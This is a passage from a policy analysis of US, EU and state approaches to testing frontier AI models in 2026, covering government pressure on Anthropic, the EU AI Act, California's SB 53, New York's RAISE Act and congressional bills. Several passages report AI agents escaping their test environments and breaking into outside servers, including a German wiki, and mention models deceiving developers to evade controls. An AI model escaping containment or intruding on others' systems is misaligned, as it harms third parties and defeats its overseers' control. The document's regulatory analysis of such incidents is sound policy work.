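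It is harder to tell how freely the companies acted. They consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so the government may have suggested some of the restrictions. The companies could refuse any request, but they couldn't appeal it because it wasn't an order. The government had forced Anthropic to turn off two models that June, which would make any later request harder for the company to ignore.

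### How buyers could make testing necessary

None of these episodes involved a penalty for refusing a government test. The government could create one through purchasing, without changing Executive Order 14409. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He could add a clause requiring the NSA's review in the same way, and a developer that refused the review would lose the sale.

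The size of that loss depends on whether the rule covers only the government's own purchases or also those of its contractors. Suppose taking part in testing would cost a company $10 million in staff time and delays. The company makes $4 million a year in profit from federal agencies and another $30 million from government contractors. If only the agencies must use a tested model, refusing for a year would cost the company $4 million, which is less than the cost of taking part. If contractors must use one too, the company could lose $34 million, and refusing makes no commercial sense. These figures are invented, but Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon's label could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in canceled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

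Testing can become an expectation even when no clause requires it. After Trump signed the order, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that a voluntary program with many participants tends to become the standard for judging companies that stay out. Those companies may then face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. The firm compared this to California's certification scheme for AI vendors, which covers only sales to the state but could influence what other buyers expect.

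The government can't use its purchasing power to pressure most Chinese developers, and it has less leverage over a company whose product it needs, because it can't easily threaten to stop buying. The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos within weeks of the supply-chain designation, and officials were discussing further work with the company.

### Can informal power replace enforcement?

One argument for informal pressure is its speed. The June directive took two models off the market within hours, which neither CAISI nor the NSA's review program has the authority to do. Companies that know the government can act this way have a reason to listen when testers find a flaw. VandeHei called the government's handling of the encryption findings "smart, proactive thinking". Secrecy probably helped in that case, since attackers might have learned where to look from an open legal process.

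Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeals case, also makes an argument from democracy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he says a company can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He has a point about who should decide how the military fights. His argument supports choosing another supplier, but it doesn't justify making a housing regulator stop using Claude, or making a military contractor stop using it for unrelated work.

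The repair model shows when such a penalty would lead a company to fix a flaw. Let p₀ be the chance of a penalty if the company leaves the flaw in place, and p₁ the chance if it fixes it. With a repair cost C and a penalty L, the company repairs the flaw when

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

A large penalty gives a company little reason to fix a flaw unless the repair makes the penalty much less likely. Suppose the repair costs $2 million and the penalty would cost $100 million. If the repair lowers the chance of a penalty from 6% to 1%, it saves $5 million on average, so the company makes the repair. If the chance falls only to 5%, because officials mostly punish companies for other reasons, the repair saves $1 million on average, so the company leaves the flaw alone.

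By this measure, the supply-chain label did nothing to support safety testing. Anthropic could have avoided the label by lifting two restrictions that it based partly on its own tests, so the pressure discouraged acting on test results. The June directive was closer to enforcement, since it apparently responded to a failure of safeguards. But it doesn't show other developers how serious a jailbreak has to be before the government intervenes. The government's response to the encryption findings was the most clearly connected to a test, but it was reportedly only a request.

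Unpredictable power also favors companies on good terms with the administration. Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing them. A developer that concluded it could be punished for criticism might spend more on its relations with the White House without spending more on safeguards. It might also tell the testers less, because any flaw it reported could be used to justify a directive it had no time to contest.

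The public may know about only some of these interventions. VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime", the same complaint Protect Democracy made in its lawsuit. He didn't name the models or the legal power officials used. The June shutdown may be one of the cases he meant, but if there were others, some developers have already needed the government's approval in practice, under unpublished rules.

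## Laws and bills that would back AI testing with penalties

The federal officials who acted against Anthropic in 2026 used laws written for other purposes, so developers could hardly know in advance what would bring a penalty. A law on AI testing can set out the duties and fines beforehand. The European Union has such a law, and California and New York have narrower ones that deal mostly with disclosure. None of the three main proposals in Congress has become law.

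### What the EU requires of the riskiest models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many kinds of AI and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", including open-weight models, that are capable enough to cause serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, poses systemic risk.

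A company that offers such a model in the EU must test it with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming, and document the tests. It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company can run the tests itself and doesn't need approval to release the model.

For new models these duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its powers build on one another:

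1. It can demand documents and information from the company.
2. If the answers don't settle whether the company has complied, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including the source code.
3. If that testing raises a "serious and substantiated concern", it can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn.
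4. It can fine a company that breaks the rules, gives misleading answers or refuses access.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under the repair model, a safeguard costing €12 million would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a maximum fine by more than 2 percentage points. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the safeguard would have to lower the chance of a fine by more than 20 percentage points.

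The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so the Commission could ask how a chatbot treats different groups, but this is unlikely to be a priority. Most leading American developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Act deals with bias mainly in separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

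### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began using its new powers after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from their test environments that summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed on October 14 that the Commission had asked both companies for details of the breaches, including whether they had affected any organizations in the EU. One of OpenAI's agents had reportedly hacked a German wiki, so at least one EU organization may well have been affected.

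On December 4 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of December 6, the Commission had not fined either company or restricted any of their models.

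The Act may not cover the two companies' incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

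The Act's exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The agents did reach real organizations' computers, but they did so by accident, which doesn't fit that definition well. The Commission could cite the Act's preamble, which refers to managing systemic risk over a model's entire life cycle, but a preamble can't override an exemption in the law itself.

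The Commission would have a stronger case if a company later released the same model in the EU, because the duty to assess and reduce the model's risks would then clearly apply. The company would have to explain what it had done about the escape. If the company didn't release the model, the Act may have the same gap as Executive Order 14409, whose review begins only when a model is nearly ready for its first outside users.

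### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

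When one of these developers releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

Companies could break the 2023 White House pledges without penalty. Under SB 53, a company writes its own promises, but breaking them is illegal. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its promises when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misbehavior by a model this good at hacking, and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

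A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to write a vaguer one. Stelling and colleagues had already found much vague wording before the law took effect.

SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Agents that break into another company's servers without injuring anyone may not meet either definition, which would explain why Axios found that state laws didn't cover the Hugging Face breach.

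Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought New York's RAISE Act close to SB 53 before she signed it in December 2025. The act gives companies less time to report incidents than SB 53 does, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
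| Must the company test? | Yes | Only as its own framework promises | Only as its own framework promises |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Government approval before release? | No | No | No |
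| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |
| Publicly known fines | None | None | None possible yet |

Lawmakers in both states had tried to go further. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The RAISE Act contained a similar ban when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, but Hochul's changes removed the ban. So a company in either state could find that its model is dangerous, disclose the finding, and still release the model if its framework allows that.

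The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. Most of the pressure to comply probably comes from publicity and from lawsuits that could use a company's disclosures as evidence. The approach is still spreading. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to enact such a law.

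### The three main bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to override state laws, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to back the bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI (2026).

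Seven weeks later they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praises their speed. The bill would have required independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have set uniform national rules to avoid a "patchwork" of state ones.

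*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws.

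By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, and two stronger proposals had appeared. The table is based on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status | Not law | Not law, announced December 3 | Not law, discussion draft |
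| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | A license for each advanced model | Yes |
| Approval before every release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet the standards |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New liability | None described | None described | For a model's unintended actions against third parties |
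| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Civil rights testing | None described | None described | None described |

The SAFE AI Act would change what testers can see the most. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally, the stage when the 2026 escapes happened. A developer would be liable for the damage if its agent broke into someone else's servers. The bill would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities, and Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

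H.R. 9363 would do nearly the opposite, denying CAISI any enforcement authority. Congress has not yet decided whether CAISI should only test AI systems or also regulate them.

Civil rights are missing from these debates because the bills concentrate on catastrophes. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) used SB 53's thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage in a single incident. A hiring model that unfairly rejected a million applicants one at a time wouldn't meet those thresholds. States could still address that harm because the new bills wouldn't override stronger state laws, but only if states can defend those laws against federal lawsuits like the one over Colorado's.

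None of the three bills is close to passing. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help, but the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Trump could also veto a bill. In September he still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

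Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, but mention no penalty for missing the deadline.

### Why some want testing to be compulsory

On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They welcomed the companies' voluntary steps but wrote that these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Rep. Sara Jacobs makes the same case for her bill, saying that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

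Much of this argument is about the companies that don't volunteer. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff explains that he wants a law because it would place independent monitors in every frontier company. A careful company does little to protect the public if a careless competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month later.

Competition also makes repairs more expensive for the careful company, so a law that applies to every competitor can lower the cost of a repair as well as punish a company for not making it. To use invented figures, suppose fixing a flaw costs $2 million in engineers' time and delays a release by a month, during which customers worth $30 million go to a competitor. If leaving the flaw in place has an expected cost of $10 million, the company won't accept a $32 million cost to fix it. But if a law makes every competitor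 fix such flaws before release, customers have fewer alternatives, and the lost sales might fall to $5 million. The repair would then cost $7 million in total and be worthwhile.

The effect weakens if the law doesn't cover some competitors. The EU's rules cover any company that offers its model there, wherever the company is based. If a law bound only American developers, they would lose customers to Chinese ones.

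### Are the tests good enough to block a model?

OpenAI has also proposed a federal framework that includes outside audits and evaluations for severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, objected that the framework's most important requirements rely on methods "that do not yet exist".

Test errors matter more when a result can stop a release. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, a test that catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones would miss 2 dangerous models and flag 9 safe ones.

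Dangerous models flagged: 10 × 0.80 = 8

Safe models flagged: 90 × 0.10 = 9

A regulator that blocked every flagged model would block more safe models than dangerous ones and still let two dangerous ones through. False alarms do more harm when a test has legal force, because a company can lose a product over one that would only have led to a few meetings if the test were advisory.

The regulator could block a model only if it also failed a second test. If the second test were equally accurate and made its errors independently, only about one safe model would fail both, but about four dangerous models would now get through. Which of these mistakes is worse depends on how much harm the dangerous models could do, and legislators are better placed than testers to decide that.

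The objection is strong against automatic bans but much weaker against compulsory access. A law can require companies to submit their models without making any single score decisive, as the EU's does. Testers also need models to develop better methods, so requiring access only once tests are mature could mean a long wait. Many countries are also weak at evaluation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

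### Delay and regulatory capture

Compulsory schemes are slow to start. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 but couldn't fine a model developer under it until August 2026. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the wait the bill's biggest problem. Developers could release several generations of models in that time.

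Licensing can also slow down repairs. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. If a regulator had to approve every changed version, customers might have kept using the vulnerable version for weeks. A licensing law would need to let companies make urgent security fixes first and explain them afterwards.

When AI companies propose laws for their own industry, there is a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon,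 a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would also override some state laws.

The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but evaluators would still rely on developers for work. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

Anthropic called these "sensible policies". But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That could happen if courts read the high threshold as a limit on powers the government already has, such as the export controls it used in June. Requiring an imminent risk is a particular problem, because a model that makes biological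 weapons easier to build may not cause harm until years after its release.

Regulatory capture can also work through compliance costs, which weigh more heavily on smaller developers. A law that cost every developer $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.025% from one with $20 billion. The July version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with this by giving smaller developers lighter duties, and SB 53 exempts companies below its revenue threshold from most of its requirements.

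Companies can capture voluntary programs too. The largest AI companies helped shape the NSA's review framework, which smaller ones still can't read. A statute has to be public, so critics can at least see whom its clauses favor.

### Would companies share less?

People who want testing to stay voluntary worry mainly that AI companies will tell less to a body that can punish them, but nobody has yet measured whether this happens. The EU's inquiry may provide some early evidence, since both companies disclosed their escapes publicly and now face possible fines. If later incidents become public only through leaks or victims, that would suggest the threat of punishment had made companies disclose less.

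American aviation offers one way around the problem. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and others report safety problems. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, pays for the system but doesn't receive the names of the people who file reports. The agency generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

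AI would be harder to handle this way because so few companies develop frontier models. Removing a company's name from a report wouldn't hide much if only three companies could have built the model. But Congress could still let CAISI keep testing models and receiving confidential reports, and have another office enforce the law and collect its own evidence. The law could reduce or waive the fine for a company that promptly reported and fixed a flaw, and impose the full fine on one that hid it.

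The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI some of the work of both testing and enforcement. Testers could then act quickly on what they found, but the bill would also end the arrangement under which companies have been showing CAISI their unreleased models.

### From voluntary standards to law

Some people see voluntary testing as a step toward regulation. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) takes this view of Executive Order 14409. It says voluntary rules are quick to write and draw companies into the process, but argues that they were "never meant to be a permanent solution" and warns against a decade of commitments with no accountability.

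Boiler regulation is an encouraging precedent. An explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, and the state passed a boiler safety law two years later. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a voluntary national code. States and cities then wrote it into their laws, so inspectors could enforce a standard that engineers had already written.

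NIST's cybersecurity framework began as voluntary guidance in 2014. Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in 2017, but it stayed voluntary for most private companies. California's SB 53 is the closest example in AI of a voluntary practice becoming mandatory. Several developers had published safety frameworks by choice, and 16 companies promised to do so at the Seoul summit in 2024. Less than two years later, the law required the largest developers to publish them.

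The history of genetic engineering shows that voluntary limits may never be backed by law. Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed in 1975 on limits for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, the National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines for research it funded. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s that would have extended the guidelines to private companies, but passed none. The feared accidents didn't happen, so the pressure for a law faded.

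*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how regulation of frontier models might develop in steps. Companies would first have to share the results of their own safety tests. Independent bodies such as the AI safety institutes would then test the models too. Eventually a regulator could use those tests to decide whether to authorize a risky model's release, and could ask for more safeguards if the results weren't good enough. Each step would give officials experience they need for the next.

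When Belfield wrote this in September 2024, Biden's order already required American developers to report their test results, so the first step seemed to be in place. Trump revoked the order four months later. The laws in California and New York, which a president can't revoke, have since restored part of that step.
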